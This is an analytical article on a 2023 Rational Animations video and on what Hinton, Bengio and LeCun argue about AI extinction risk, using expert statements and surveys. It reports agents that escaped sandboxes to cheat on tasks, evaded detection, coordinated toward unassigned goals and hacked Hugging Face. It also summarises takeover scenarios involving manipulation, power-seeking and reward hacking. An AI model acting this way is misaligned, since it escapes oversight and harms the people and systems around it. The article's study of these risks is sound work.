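# "Will AI kill everyone?": Rational Animations' 2023 video on what Hinton, Bengio and LeCun say about extinction risk

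## The video and the article it was made from

*Will AI kill everyone? Here's what the godfathers of AI have to say* is a short animated video released by the YouTube channel Rational Animations in August 2023. It covers what three celebrated computer scientists think of extinction risk, the chance that advanced AI leads to the death of all people. Two of them, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had publicly warned that spring about where AI might lead. The third, Yann LeCun, thought such warnings were badly overblown. The scriptwriter, who uses the name jai, concludes that nobody can still dismiss the danger as a fringe idea that real AI experts ignore.

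The channel's main writer, who posts as Writer, announced the video on 19 August 2023 on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk. The script was posted there and on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their time and money. According to a note above it, jai wrote both the script and the article it was based on, a forum post from early May. The posted script is a working copy, and in two places it includes two alternative wordings, of which the narrator can have spoken only one.

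In the script, jai argues that many experts, including some of the most eminent, take the danger of extinction from AI seriously. Almost everything in the video therefore depends on who those experts are. The script does not answer the question in the video's title. It gives no probability of extinction and does not explain how AI might kill anyone.

### Three men and one prize

The Turing Award is the highest prize in computer science. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) gives it every year, and the winners share $1 million. On 27 March 2019, ACM (2019) named Hinton, Bengio and LeCun joint winners of the 2018 award for their work on deep neural networks, programs in which many layers of simple units learn from examples. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are built on that work. In the script, jai compares the award to the Nobel Prize. Bengio made the same comparison on the day of the announcement,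 in *Yoshua Bengio is awarded the 'the Nobel Prize of computing'*, published by Mila, the Quebec research institute he founded.

ACM headed its announcement "Fathers of the Deep Learning Revolution". "Godfathers of AI" is the journalists' nickname, and they have sometimes used it for Hinton alone. Fortune (2023) and O'Brien (2023), in the Associated Press report *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*, both did so in the first days of May 2023. The World Economic Forum (2026) still applies it to all three. The video uses "godfathers" only in its title, and the script uses "pioneers" instead.

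Before the prize, LeCun had done postdoctoral research under Hinton and worked with Bengio at Bell Labs in the early 1990s, as GeekWire recounted at the time of the award. Their shared background is why their disagreement made news. Most people cannot judge a technical dispute, so they compare credentials, and here both sides won the same prize for the same work. Neither side can dismiss the other as outsiders who do not understand neural networks.

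The three differed more in their employers than in their credentials. LeCun worked for Meta, the parent company of Facebook, and Hinton had spent about a decade at Google. Bengio, as O'Brien noted, was the only one who never took a job with a technology giant, though he was advising Microsoft's AI initiative when he won the prize. ACM awarded the prize for conceptual and engineering breakthroughs, which don't prove that the winners are good at forecasting catastrophe.

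### From the pause letter to the video

Both of jai's texts belong to a few months in which the public argument about AI moved very quickly:

- 29 March 2023: Bengio signed an open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The date comes from Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*.
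- 1 May: The New York Times published an interview with Hinton, who had left Google and wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Fortune reported the same day that he regretted his life's work because of how people could misuse it.
- 4 May: jai posted the source article on the EA Forum.
- 22 May: Bengio (2023), in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, set out how an AI system might slip out of human control and do catastrophic harm.
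- 30 May: the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement on extinction risk with a long list of expert signatures (the CAIS statement).
- 19 August: the video appeared on the forums.

The source article was published on 4 May. The forum lists it under that date, and in the text jai puts Hinton's departure three days earlier, which fits the interview. The article was written quickly, while the story was still developing. The day before, O'Brien had reported that Bengio largely shared Hinton's concerns, and had mentioned LeCun only as the third winner of the prize. It was jai who contrasted LeCun with the other two. At the top of the article, jai noted that it was mainly for readers outside effective altruism, which may partly explain why it was so easy to turn into a video for the general public.

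On 4 May jai could draw on the pause letter and Hinton's resignation, but Bengio's essay and the CAIS statement did not yet exist. The video could have used both, since they had been public for more than eleven weeks when it came out.

### How the script argues

In about 500 words, jai moves from the laureates to the companies and then to the whole profession. The script opens with the Turing Award and names its winners. It quotes two short remarks by Hinton from around the time he left Google, then one sentence from Bengio's essay on rogue AI. The two quotations from LeCun are both about the people who fear AI, and neither gives a reason to think AI is safe. jai then argues that LeCun is misrepresenting his field, because researchers have reached no consensus that their work is safe and many are increasingly worried.

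To show that the worry extends beyond two professors, jai cites the three companies that the script ranks as the leading AI laboratories. The sources are a magazine interview with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind; Anthropic's public statement of its views on safety; and an OpenAI blog post about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all intellectual tasks at least as well as a person. After quoting a sentence from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, jai concludes that the "fringe idea" objection fails. The last person cited is Alan Turing, the British mathematician the prize is named after, who in 1951 expected machines to take control eventually.

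In the script, LeCun is alone against seven other voices, counting OpenAI and Altman separately and including Turing. A debate about whether AI is dangerous would need the reasoning of both sides, and the script has very little of either. Testimony is the right kind of evidence for the narrower question of whether serious people are worried, but it is harder to say whether these quotations are enough.

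### What changed between May and August

The script repeats much of the article almost word for word, including Hinton's remarks, LeCun's two quotations, the denial of a consensus on safety, the three company statements and the sentence saying that the "fringe idea" objection no longer holds. The video's main conclusion was therefore already written by 4 May, before Bengio published the essay that now helps support it. The video's opening is a little more detailed, since YouTube viewers may need to be told what the Turing Award is. The other changes affect how strong the case is.

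Bengio's part changed most. The article reports that he endorsed a pause on research into more capable AI because people understand very little of what could go wrong. The script replaces both the pause and his reason for it with his definition of a rogue AI, which is roughly an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity, and might endanger the species. The definition is more alarming to listen to, and I think most readers would take it for the stronger passage.

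The definition is weaker evidence of Bengio's views, though, than the public support for a pause that it replaced. His support suggests that he takes the danger seriously, but someone can define a kind of system without believing it will ever exist. Bengio argues later in the essay that people could build such systems, but jai doesn't quote that part.

The script also changes Bengio's term "potentially rogue AI" to "rogue AI". His definition covers any system that could do catastrophic harm, including one that never does any. Without "potentially", the term sounds like a description of a machine that has already turned against people. The script also omits the pause, which was the article's only proposal for addressing the risk, and so has no policy content.

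The video adds a sentence from Altman that makes the company section more alarming. The three statements from the article are a plea for care, an admission of uncertainty and a decision to act as if the risks were existential. Altman goes further and calls superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. jai's article gives the month and year of each company quotation. The script omits these dates and introduces Altman's line with "once said", so viewers can't tell whether he said it that spring or many years before.

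In the script, jai is more polite about LeCun than in the article, but also more certain that he is misrepresenting the field. In the article, jai shrugs that LeCun believes what he believes, then writes that "it's fair to say" he is misrepresenting the field. In the script, jai first calls him "a highly accomplished researcher", then changes "fair to say" to "clear". jai also adds "whether he realizes it or not", which allows for an honest mistake, and supports the charge by citing recent comments by Bengio and Hinton. That is better than the article, which gives no support, but two people's comments are a narrow basis for a verdict about a whole profession.

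The largest change comes at the end. In the article, jai wrote that deep uncertainty, together with "a decent chance" of extreme danger, appeared to be the "dominant perspective among experts". The headline also attributed a belief in possible extreme danger to most leading AI experts. The script drops both majority claims, leaving "a growing share of experts". This claim is much easier to defend, because a view's share can grow, for example from 2% to 4%, without the view becoming more common than its rivals.

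But the view that jai attributes to these experts became stronger. In the article, they do not know how dangerous AI is and fear that it may be very dangerous, whereas in the script they are "echoing" Turing, who thought that people should expect the machines to take over. Expecting an outcome is much stronger than giving it a decent chance. The script therefore attributes a bolder opinion to fewer people, and it is not obvious that this claim is easier to defend than the article's.

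### The missing statement

The script never mentions the CAIS statement, which is surprising because the statement fits jai's argument better than most of what the script contains. It is explicitly about extinction, and according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), both worried laureates and the heads of all three companies signed it. The organisers' purpose was also close to jai's. They explain in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* that they want to make widely known how many experts now take the most severe risks seriously. The press covered the statement at once, for instance in The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*.

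The statement came out 26 days after the article, so only the script could have included it. Jai was still revising the script on or after 22 May, because it quotes Bengio's essay from that date. That was at most eight days before the statement or possibly after it, and the video came out eleven weeks after the statement. In the forum posts, neither jai nor Writer explains the omission. The script therefore builds its case from remarks made on different occasions about somewhat different dangers, although a single sentence about extinction, signed by the same people, was already public when the video came out.

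## What Hinton, Bengio and LeCun each argue

The three laureates gave their reasons outside the video's script, mostly in 2023 and early 2024. All three expect machines to eventually become more intelligent than people, but they disagree about how soon and about whether people can keep such machines safe.

### Hinton and the problem of control

One of Hinton's two remarks comes from an interview with CNN's Jake Tapper on 2 May 2023, the day after news broke that he had left Google. Korn's *Why the 'Godfather of AI' decided he had to 'blow the whistle'* quotes him as saying it was not clear to him "that we can solve this problem", meaning how to stop machines smarter than people from gaining control over people. He also called for a big effort to find a solution and admitted that he didn't have one. Without that context, the line in the script sounds more hopeless than it was.

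The other remark, that AI "could figure out how to kill humans", is harder to trace. Korn doesn't report it, and jai writes only that Hinton was "agreeing" with it, so the wording may well be an interviewer's. That would make it weaker evidence, because people in live interviews sometimes accept a dramatic phrase they wouldn't have chosen. But this makes little difference overall, since what Hinton told CNN in his own words was alarming enough.

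Hinton's argument begins with a change of mind about how good the machines are. He had spent 50 years trying to make computers learn a bit like the brain. He told the Guardian, in remarks that Fortune (2023) repeated, that he had realised only "very recently" that the big models are much better than the brain. Part of their advantage is the amount of experience they can absorb. MIT Sloan, reporting a talk he gave that year, compared AI to a doctor who has seen 100 million patients.

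Hinton told Tapper that if such a system became much smarter than people, it would be very good at manipulation, having learned that from humans, and could get around restrictions because it knows how to program. He added that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones. He also described to the BBC a "nightmare scenario" in which AI systems set themselves goals such as gaining power (Taylor, 2023). They could seek power without hating anyone, because power is useful for almost any purpose.

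The argument about control generalises from a few cases, none of which involves a machine that people designed. LeCun's counterexample is that the cleverest people are seldom in charge, but the differences in intelligence between people are tiny compared with the gap that Hinton fears. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton offered his own exception, which is that a baby can control its mother because she cares about it. He suggested that developers should try to build something like maternal instincts into AI. The task would then be to make a superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field) care about people rather than to restrain it, and nobody has yet shown how to do either reliably.

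When CBS asked Hinton in March 2023 for the chance that AI would wipe out humanity, he laughed and said it was somewhere between zero and 100 percent, then settled on "not inconceivable". The exchange is in a forum post, *Geoffrey Hinton—Full "not inconceivable" quote*. In December 2024 he told BBC radio that he put the chance at 10 to 20 percent within 30 years. In a June 2025 podcast interview he called the figure a gut feeling, and explained that people still make these systems and are fairly ingenious. He therefore seems to be assuming a good deal of successful safety work, and his estimate would presumably be higher if nobody did any.

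Hinton agreed with Bengio about the danger, but he didn't sign the pause letter that Bengio signed. He told CNN that if people in America stopped working on AI, people in China wouldn't.

### Bengio's argument, step by step

The definition of a rogue AI that the script quotes is the first thing in Bengio's essay, and he needs several more steps to connect it to the real world:

1. Machines can reach human-level intelligence, because brains are biological machines. To reject this, Bengio writes, someone would have to believe that intelligence has a supernatural ingredient or that it is more than computation.
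2. A computer that could learn as well as a person would generally surpass people. It could copy itself onto many machines and pool what the copies learn, and it could read the whole internet fairly quickly.
3. People could therefore build a superintelligence that sets and pursues its own goals. Researchers already train goal-directed systems by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards.
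4. Such a system would be potentially rogue unless its goals strictly include the well-being of humanity and the biosphere.
5. Once people know how to build superintelligence, they could build a potentially rogue one, since they don't yet know how to align it (make its goals match what people want).

The requirement about goals follows almost directly from the definition, and it is very demanding. Bengio counts a superintelligence as potentially rogue if nobody can guarantee that it will avoid harm, even if it would in fact behave well. He also concludes only that people *could* build one. He raises this objection himself and replies by describing how it might happen.

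Bengio argues that the simplest way for a rogue AI to arise is for someone to build it deliberately. If the method becomes public and the hardware cheap enough, a few genocidal people could build one and tell it to destroy humanity. He contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which need huge capital and expertise and each destroy only a city or region.

The other ways are accidental. A system given one goal may adopt subgoals that its users never thought of. In Bengio's example, an AI told to fix climate change designs a virus that kills much of humanity, because people are the main obstacle and the instructions were unclear about harm. Companies and armies would also have reasons to give their systems more autonomy, since more autonomous systems may compete better. And a system might discover that it can cheat to obtain its reward, and could then prioritize protecting that reward over anything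 its makers wanted.

These routes make the danger more believable, but Bengio doesn't estimate how likely any of them is. He also says little about defence. A rogue AI would have to defeat people who by then had powerful AI systems of their own, though this may not help them if attack is easier than defence. A single engineered virus might do terrible damage however many good systems there were, but their help could be decisive against a rogue AI that needed years to accumulate power.

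In 2023 Bengio thought that dangerous systems of this kind did not yet exist and that language models, the programs behind chatbots, had little or no agency. He proposed banning powerful systems with autonomy and agency, through national laws and a treaty like those on nuclear arms. The safest AI he could imagine had no agency and only understood the world, as a scientist might. He has since made this idea his research programme, and in June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that works on such a "Scientist AI". LawZero was preparing to expand to Berlin in November 2026, according to Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI*.

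Bengio's tone is now more urgent. In September 2026 he told the news agency AFP that humanity is "losing control" of the technology and needs guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls (BNN Bloomberg, *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns*, 2026). His 2023 warnings were about systems that did not exist, but by 2026 he was writing about things that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had already done.

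### What the script leaves out of LeCun's case

jai's article of 4 May 2023 quotes LeCun's remarks about "professional scaremongers" and the "simple fact" that those who fear AGI rarely build AI models, so he made both before Bengio published his essay. jai doesn't date the remarks or include the discussion around them. Surveys are a better test of such claims than quotations.

In another post from around that time, LeCun was milder. He wrote that nobody is "unconcerned", but that almost everyone thinks making superhuman AI safe is "eminently doable". He compared the remaining risk to that of driving or flying. Here he is claiming that the danger is manageable, which is easier to defend than claiming there is none.

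In TIME's 2023 interview *Yann LeCun*, LeCun explained why he disagrees with Hinton. He said that Hinton rates the intelligence of language models more highly than he does, and expects a more intelligent entity to want to take over. LeCun thinks that expectation is wrong. In his view, the desire to dominate belongs to social species with hierarchies, and evolution gave it to humans. Orangutans, which are clever but mostly solitary, lack it. He told TIME in January 2024 that people will set the goals of AI systems and would be stupid to build in a drive to dominate.

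LeCun's interviewer replied that humans, not orangutans, are the dominant species. A more serious objection is that Hinton and Bengio's argument doesn't require AI to have the instincts of a social animal. They worry that money, computers or freedom from interference would be useful to a system pursuing some ordinary goal. LeCun's point about evolution is a good answer to people who imagine an AI with human ambitions, but it doesn't address this argument.

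LeCun separately proposes that engineers could hard-wire objectives into a system so that it cannot produce any output that breaks its guardrails. He argues that choosing the guardrails would be somewhat like writing laws for people, and so less difficult than others claim. But people find loopholes in laws, and Bengio uses corporations that do this as his model of misaligned AI.

LeCun's favourite analogy is the jet airliner. Nobody in 1960 would have sent a thousand people across the Atlantic in an untested aircraft. Engineers made flying safe through decades of careful work that outsiders don't understand, and he expects AI to become safe in the same way. TIME's editors added a note that thousands of passengers died in the process. With most technologies, society can survive learning from such tragedies, but it could not learn from an accident that killed everyone, so the analogy depends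 on the early accidents being small.

If someone builds a bad system anyway, LeCun expects smarter, good AIs to defeat it, much as police deal with criminals. This addresses the gap in Bengio's essay, but it assumes that the good systems stay ahead and that defence is not much harder than attack.

Finally, LeCun argues that language models will not lead to human-level AI, and he supports this with a calculation. A large model learns from about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of roughly two bytes each, or 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second, so the child has received more than 10<sup>15</sup> bytes, over 50 times as much as the model. LeCun concludes that most human knowledge comes from experience of the world and that text is a poor substitute. But the calculation only counts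 bytes, and a child who looks at the same wall for an hour may learn very little. It also doesn't show that machines need as much data as children receive.

He has also argued that errors accumulate as a model writes. Let e be the chance that any one token makes the answer permanently wrong. If errors are independent, the chance that an answer of n tokens is still right is (1 − e)<sup>n</sup>. If e is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being right, and one of 10,000 tokens has a chance of about 1 in 22,000. The argument's weak point is the assumption that errors are permanent, because the formula doesn't apply to a model that can notice a mistake and go back.

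### LeCun after Meta

LeCun has changed jobs, but his opinions have changed less. On 18 November 2025 he confirmed that he was leaving Meta after 12 years, while the company was shifting towards more powerful language models (Fortune, 2025). His new company, AMI Labs, builds "world models", which are meant to learn how the world works from images, video and other data. Brown University (2026) reported that AMI Labs raised over $1 billion and that LeCun, in a lecture there, called the idea that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS".

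In 2023 LeCun admitted that working at Meta influenced his opinion to some extent. He has since left without becoming more worried, so Meta's influence was probably not the main reason for his views. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he tells people not to listen to the heads of AI companies because they have a vested interest in making their products sound powerful. Readers could apply similar caution to him, since he now runs a company that stands to gain if language models are a dead end.

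LeCun still rejects extinction risk outright. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, and describes him as the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about AI's risks. In the article itself, "zero concerns" refers to that year's incidents with rogue AI agents.

### The evidence of 2026

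Events have gone against LeCun's more specific claims about how near superintelligence is. In January 2024 he said that language models can't really reason and can't plan anything they weren't trained on. By October 2026 he was allowing for large exceptions, telling an audience in Seoul that current AI only reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software development, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. If his formula were right, errors should pile up fastest in long proofs and large programs. He could still be correct that understanding the physical world needs a different kind of system. But a machine might not need all of a toddler's abilities to be dangerous, and skill with software is especially relevant to whether it can escape control.

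According to 박, LeCun also said in Seoul that current AI is not clever enough to control humanity. He may well be right, but if AI is safe only because it is too weak, it could become dangerous as it improves, which is what worries Hinton and Bengio.

The year's most interesting evidence concerns whether harmful goals can arise unintended. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published in September 2026, lists agents that escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to evade detection, and coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified, such as cyberattacks. In July, OpenAI's agents, without human direction, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini that such agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and blamed "leaky" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them.

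His diagnosis of the sandboxes may well be right, but it is a weak objection to Bengio. In 2023, Bengio described an agent that does serious damage while trying to complete an assigned task, and nobody has to give such an agent a drive to dominate. But these agents seem to have been trying to do well at their tasks, and cheating on a test is far from seeking power over humanity.

The same incidents are relevant to what is probably the most important disagreement, whether people can correct errors in time. LeCun expects gradual progress, with no sudden leap to a system that rules humanity. So far the failures have been survivable, and people have found many of them and can learn from them. But people can't correct errors they don't notice, and some of the agents Bengio describes tried to evade detection.

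LeCun's own account of the sandboxes makes his position harder to defend. In June 2023, he argued that experts could be trusted to keep AI safe, that there would always be an off switch, and that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it" (Fortune, 2023). In 2026 he told Forlini that many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity and that their sandboxes were "horribly designed". The companies failed to prevent the resulting incidents, which he regards as "totally preventable".

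## Do the quotations show what AI experts believe?

The script's four conclusions need very different amounts of evidence. jai concludes that AI researchers have no consensus that their work is safe, that worry about extinction is not a fringe idea, that a growing share of experts hold it, and that LeCun is misrepresenting the field.

A few well-informed dissenters are enough to break a consensus, so Hinton and Bengio alone show that there isn't one. Their views are also strong evidence that the worry isn't a fringe one, although eminent scientists sometimes hold eccentric opinions, so it helps to know whether others share this one. Showing that the share of worried experts is growing requires counts from at least two dates, and the script has none. The charge against LeCun depends on exactly what he claimed.

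### The quotations in their original context

jai copied the quotations from the companies, Altman and Turing accurately. But of these five, only Altman's is plainly about extinction.

Hassabis was talking about haste in TIME's profile, where he criticised Facebook's old motto about moving fast and breaking things and urged his competitors to be more careful. He said that AI was "on the cusp" of making tools that could deeply damage human civilization, but he didn't mention extinction. According to *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025), he gave the interview in November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out. The interview is therefore evidence that he was already concerned, but it can't show that concern grew in 2023.

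In the sentence quoted from *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic admits it doesn't know how hard safety will be and says it could be anywhere from "very easy to impossible". Viewers who hear only that will probably remember "impossible", but the company goes straight on to describe three possibilities. In the optimistic one, existing methods are already largely sufficient and safety failures are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible, but people can prevent it with enough focused work. In the pessimistic one, the problem is essentially unsolvable and nobody should build very advanced AI. Anthropic doesn't choose between them, though it wants to act as if the worst may be true until there is enough evidence against it.

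OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* uses the word "existential", which covers extinction and other permanent disasters for humanity. But the company promises to operate *as if* the risks are existential, which is a policy and not a forecast. In the same post, OpenAI writes that stopping AGI development forever would be neither possible nor desirable.

Altman's sentence opens his 2015 blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*, and he means it literally. He explains that the machine wouldn't have to be evil to wipe people out, because it could do so while pursuing some other goal that needed the resources they use. By "greatest threat" he means the one most likely to kill everyone. He thought other dangers, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but less likely to do that. The script introduces him as OpenAI's current chief executive, but he wrote the post months before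 the company existed.

Turing's words come from a 1951 talk, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", in which he asks his audience to assume, for the sake of argument, that intelligent machines are possible. The ellipsis leaves out the sentence giving his reasons, which are that the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. The omission is harmless, and the sentence would have helped jai's case.

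The words jai cuts from either end of the quotation matter more. Turing said that the machines would take control in the way described in *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's satirical novel of 1872. Just before the quoted words, he said that intellectuals would have plenty to do in trying to understand the machines, so he was imagining people who were still alive. Scholars disagree about how seriously he meant it. Jack Copeland, who edited his writings, called such passages "comic-strip stuff", while others find a serious point behind the irony. Experts who fear extinction are therefore not saying quite the same thing as Turing.

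Two of the company quotations also count slightly against the impression the script gives. Hassabis complained that "not everybody is thinking about those things", and OpenAI mentioned people in the field who think the risks are fictitious. So even the worried leaders believed that some of their colleagues weren't worried. The field had no consensus on whether AI was safe or dangerous.

### The CAIS statement

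The CAIS statement would have spared jai most of these problems. Its signatories endorsed a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The organisers thought people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and kept the statement short to make this easier.

The Center for AI Safety verified the signatures by email or personal contact. Besides Hinton, Bengio and the three company heads, the signatories included Martin Hellman, another Turing Award winner, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI. David Silver and Ilya Sutskever, two of the scientists behind the Go-playing program AlphaGo and the GPT models, also signed. LeCun did not sign, and the Center for AI Safety pointed out that Meta's leaders were missing.

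All the signatories endorsed the same words about extinction, so readers don't have to guess whether Hassabis's plea for care or Anthropic's uncertainty extends to everyone dying. Several signatories had also built the best-known AI systems of the time, which is relevant to LeCun's remark about who builds AI models.

Someone could still sign the statement while thinking that the chance of extinction is only 1%, since even that would be worth a great deal of effort to reduce. The list of signatures also doesn't show how many other experts would have refused to sign, so it can't show what share are worried or whether that share is growing.

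In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, published a stronger statement. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Hinton and Bengio signed it. The heads of the three companies, who were trying to build superintelligence, did not endorse the ban, although they had earlier agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority.

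### What researchers told the surveys

The best evidence about the whole profession comes from surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. The group wrote to authors from two leading machine-learning conferences in the summer of 2022, and to authors from six leading conferences and journals in October 2023, after the video came out. Respondents had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. These ranged from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example of the worst. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the results in 2025 in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

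| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers contacted | about 4,271 | 18,459 |
| Replies | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 17% | 15% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% |
| Mean chance of an extremely bad outcome | 14% | 9% |
| Share giving it at least a 10% chance | 48% | 38% |

The typical researcher therefore saw a 5% chance of something like extinction. In 2023, 48% of those who thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. These figures support the claim that the worry isn't fringe much better than the quotations do, and jai could have used the ones from 2022.

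Grace and colleagues also asked about extinction more directly, giving each respondent one of three questions at random. In 2023 the median was 5% for a general question and 5% for one about the next 100 years, but 10% for one about people being unable to control advanced AI. Depending on the question, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance. The medians are inconsistent, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction and can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Since the questions were assigned at random, their wording probably explains the difference.

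The wording is also the main problem for anyone interested in extinction itself, because all three questions were about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which could include a future in which people survive but have lost all power. In *FAQ*, a 2025 reply to critics, Grace explains that the phrase was deliberately broad, to cover anything that would effectively be the end of humanity. But Grace admits that nobody can tell how much of the 5% is literal extinction, and that some evidence suggests the fraction is low. In a smaller 2022 study that Grace and colleagues cite, the median estimate for extinction alone by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests.

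Other critics suspect that people say 5% when they mean something tiny. In one experiment, members of the public gave answers almost a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning. Grace replies that researchers who meant one in a million would have entered 0% or 1%, and that it is hard to see why they would enter 5%. Grace seems right, but the experiment is a reason not to put much weight on the exact number.

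The response rate matters because worried researchers may have been keener to answer. Grace points out that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and that respondents who had thought little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median, so the result can't be due to activists answering in greater numbers. In 2022 the organisers showed each of the two extinction questions to a random subset of participants, which is why only 149 and 162 people answered them. Some readers assumed that the rest had skipped the questions.

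### Is the share growing?

The surveys count against jai's claim about growth. The median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The share of respondents giving it at least 10% fell by ten points between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, the pause letter and the CAIS statement. With 559 answers to this question in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023, the standard error of the difference is about 2.3 points, so the fall is too large to be chance. The wider range of venues in 2023 doesn't explain it either, because Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the two original conferences held very similar opinions to the full sample.

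Support for AI safety research did grow. The share of respondents who wanted society to give it a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. If "growing concern" means this, jai was right, though most of the rise came before ChatGPT.

But the script claims that a growing share of experts are echoing Turing's expectation that machines will take control, and the surveys don't support this. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that some leading AI systems would have each of 11 traits by 2043. The median respondent gave only one trait, taking actions to attain power, less than a 50% chance.

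The evidence since then is patchy. Grace repeated the survey in 2024, but in October 2025 the results were still "coming soon". In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people at a Harvard event gave a median of around 50% on a close copy of the general extinction question. This high figure shows how much a result depends on who is asked. The respondents had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, and most AI researchers would not have been there, so it doesn't mean that concern has risen tenfold.

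### Did LeCun misrepresent the field?

LeCun's two quoted remarks are difficult to test. The first, "professional scaremongers", is an insult. The second, which he calls a "simple fact", is that people who are terrified of AGI *rarely* build AI models. Naming Hinton, Bengio and Sutskever doesn't refute this, because "rarely" allows for exceptions. The surveys don't refute it either, because somebody who gives extinction a 5% chance may not be terrified.

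On one question, most researchers leaned toward LeCun's view. Grace and colleagues asked how much of the worry about AI's future dangers comes from misunderstanding the research. In 2023, 11% answered "almost entirely" and 44% "to a large extent".

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey, reports that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. LeCun's critics could conclude that unworried AI builders haven't studied the arguments, but the lack of concern may have come first, since people who find a danger implausible have little reason to read about it.

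In a milder post from around that time, which is easier to check, LeCun wrote that almost no one believes imperfect safety will doom humanity. This may be literally true, since people who give extinction a 10% chance don't believe that it *will* happen. But he misrepresented his colleagues by also presenting his comparison with driving and flying as the common view, since nobody would board an aircraft with a 5% chance of crashing. jai's verdict is therefore partly right, but the script quotes the wrong remarks to support it.

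### How much weight the experts deserve

An accurate account of what experts believe doesn't settle how far to trust them. AI companies are the easiest to distrust, because talk of danger can make a product sound powerful and promises of caution are easy to make. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compares OpenAI's post to a good statement on climate change from ExxonMobil. Matuschak's *Anthropic* objects that Anthropic's account of its views doesn't discuss anyone's incentives, although its founders, funders and employees would all face strong pressure to speed up.

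In an example from TIME's profile of Hassabis, DeepMind's ethics board discussed whether it would be unethical to publish a more efficient way of training large models. DeepMind published the method in 2022, partly because other people already knew about it.

These are good reasons to doubt that companies will act on their warnings, but weaker reasons to think the warnings are insincere. Altman wrote about extinction before he had an AI company to promote, and Hinton left his employer to speak freely. Even if a viewer ignores all three companies, the statements of two laureates and thousands of survey responses remain.

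Another objection is that skill at building neural networks may not carry over to forecasting what they will do. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, a forum essay, credits the three men with backing neural networks when most researchers preferred symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and symbols. The three also kept working on neural networks through a period of little progress from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s.

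But they may have been right for the wrong reason, since they chose neural networks for their resemblance to the brain, which probably isn't why the networks work. Like almost everyone else, they also failed to predict how fast AI would advance in the years before 2023. The essay concludes that people should give their views more weight than most other sources on AI risk, but less than the views of experts in most other fields. Its author thinks a friend who changed his mind because of Hinton alone went too far.

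The surveys are another reason to be cautious about expert predictions. In 2023, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but put the same chance of all jobs being fully automated at 2116, although the two outcomes are almost the same. People whose forecasts shift by 69 years with the wording are not reliable forecasters. This should lower confidence in LeCun's reassurances as much as in Hinton's fears, and it is not a good reason to worry less. The script's more modest conclusions only require that well-informed people can't rule the danger out.

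Three laureates are also too few to show what AI researchers in general believe. Even if they had been drawn at random from the whole field, finding two worried people out of three would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from 9% to 99%, at the 95% confidence level. Three of the five experts in The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* said no, so a video about that panel could easily have left the opposite impression. The small sample doesn't affect the claim that there is no consensus, which needs only a few dissenters.

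A film this short can reasonably leave its title's question open and only try to persuade people to take it seriously. But the 5% median from the 2022 survey would have been a useful short answer if the narrator had called it a rough guess and explained that it also covered extremely bad outcomes other than extinction.

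## Who paid for the video and how many people it reached

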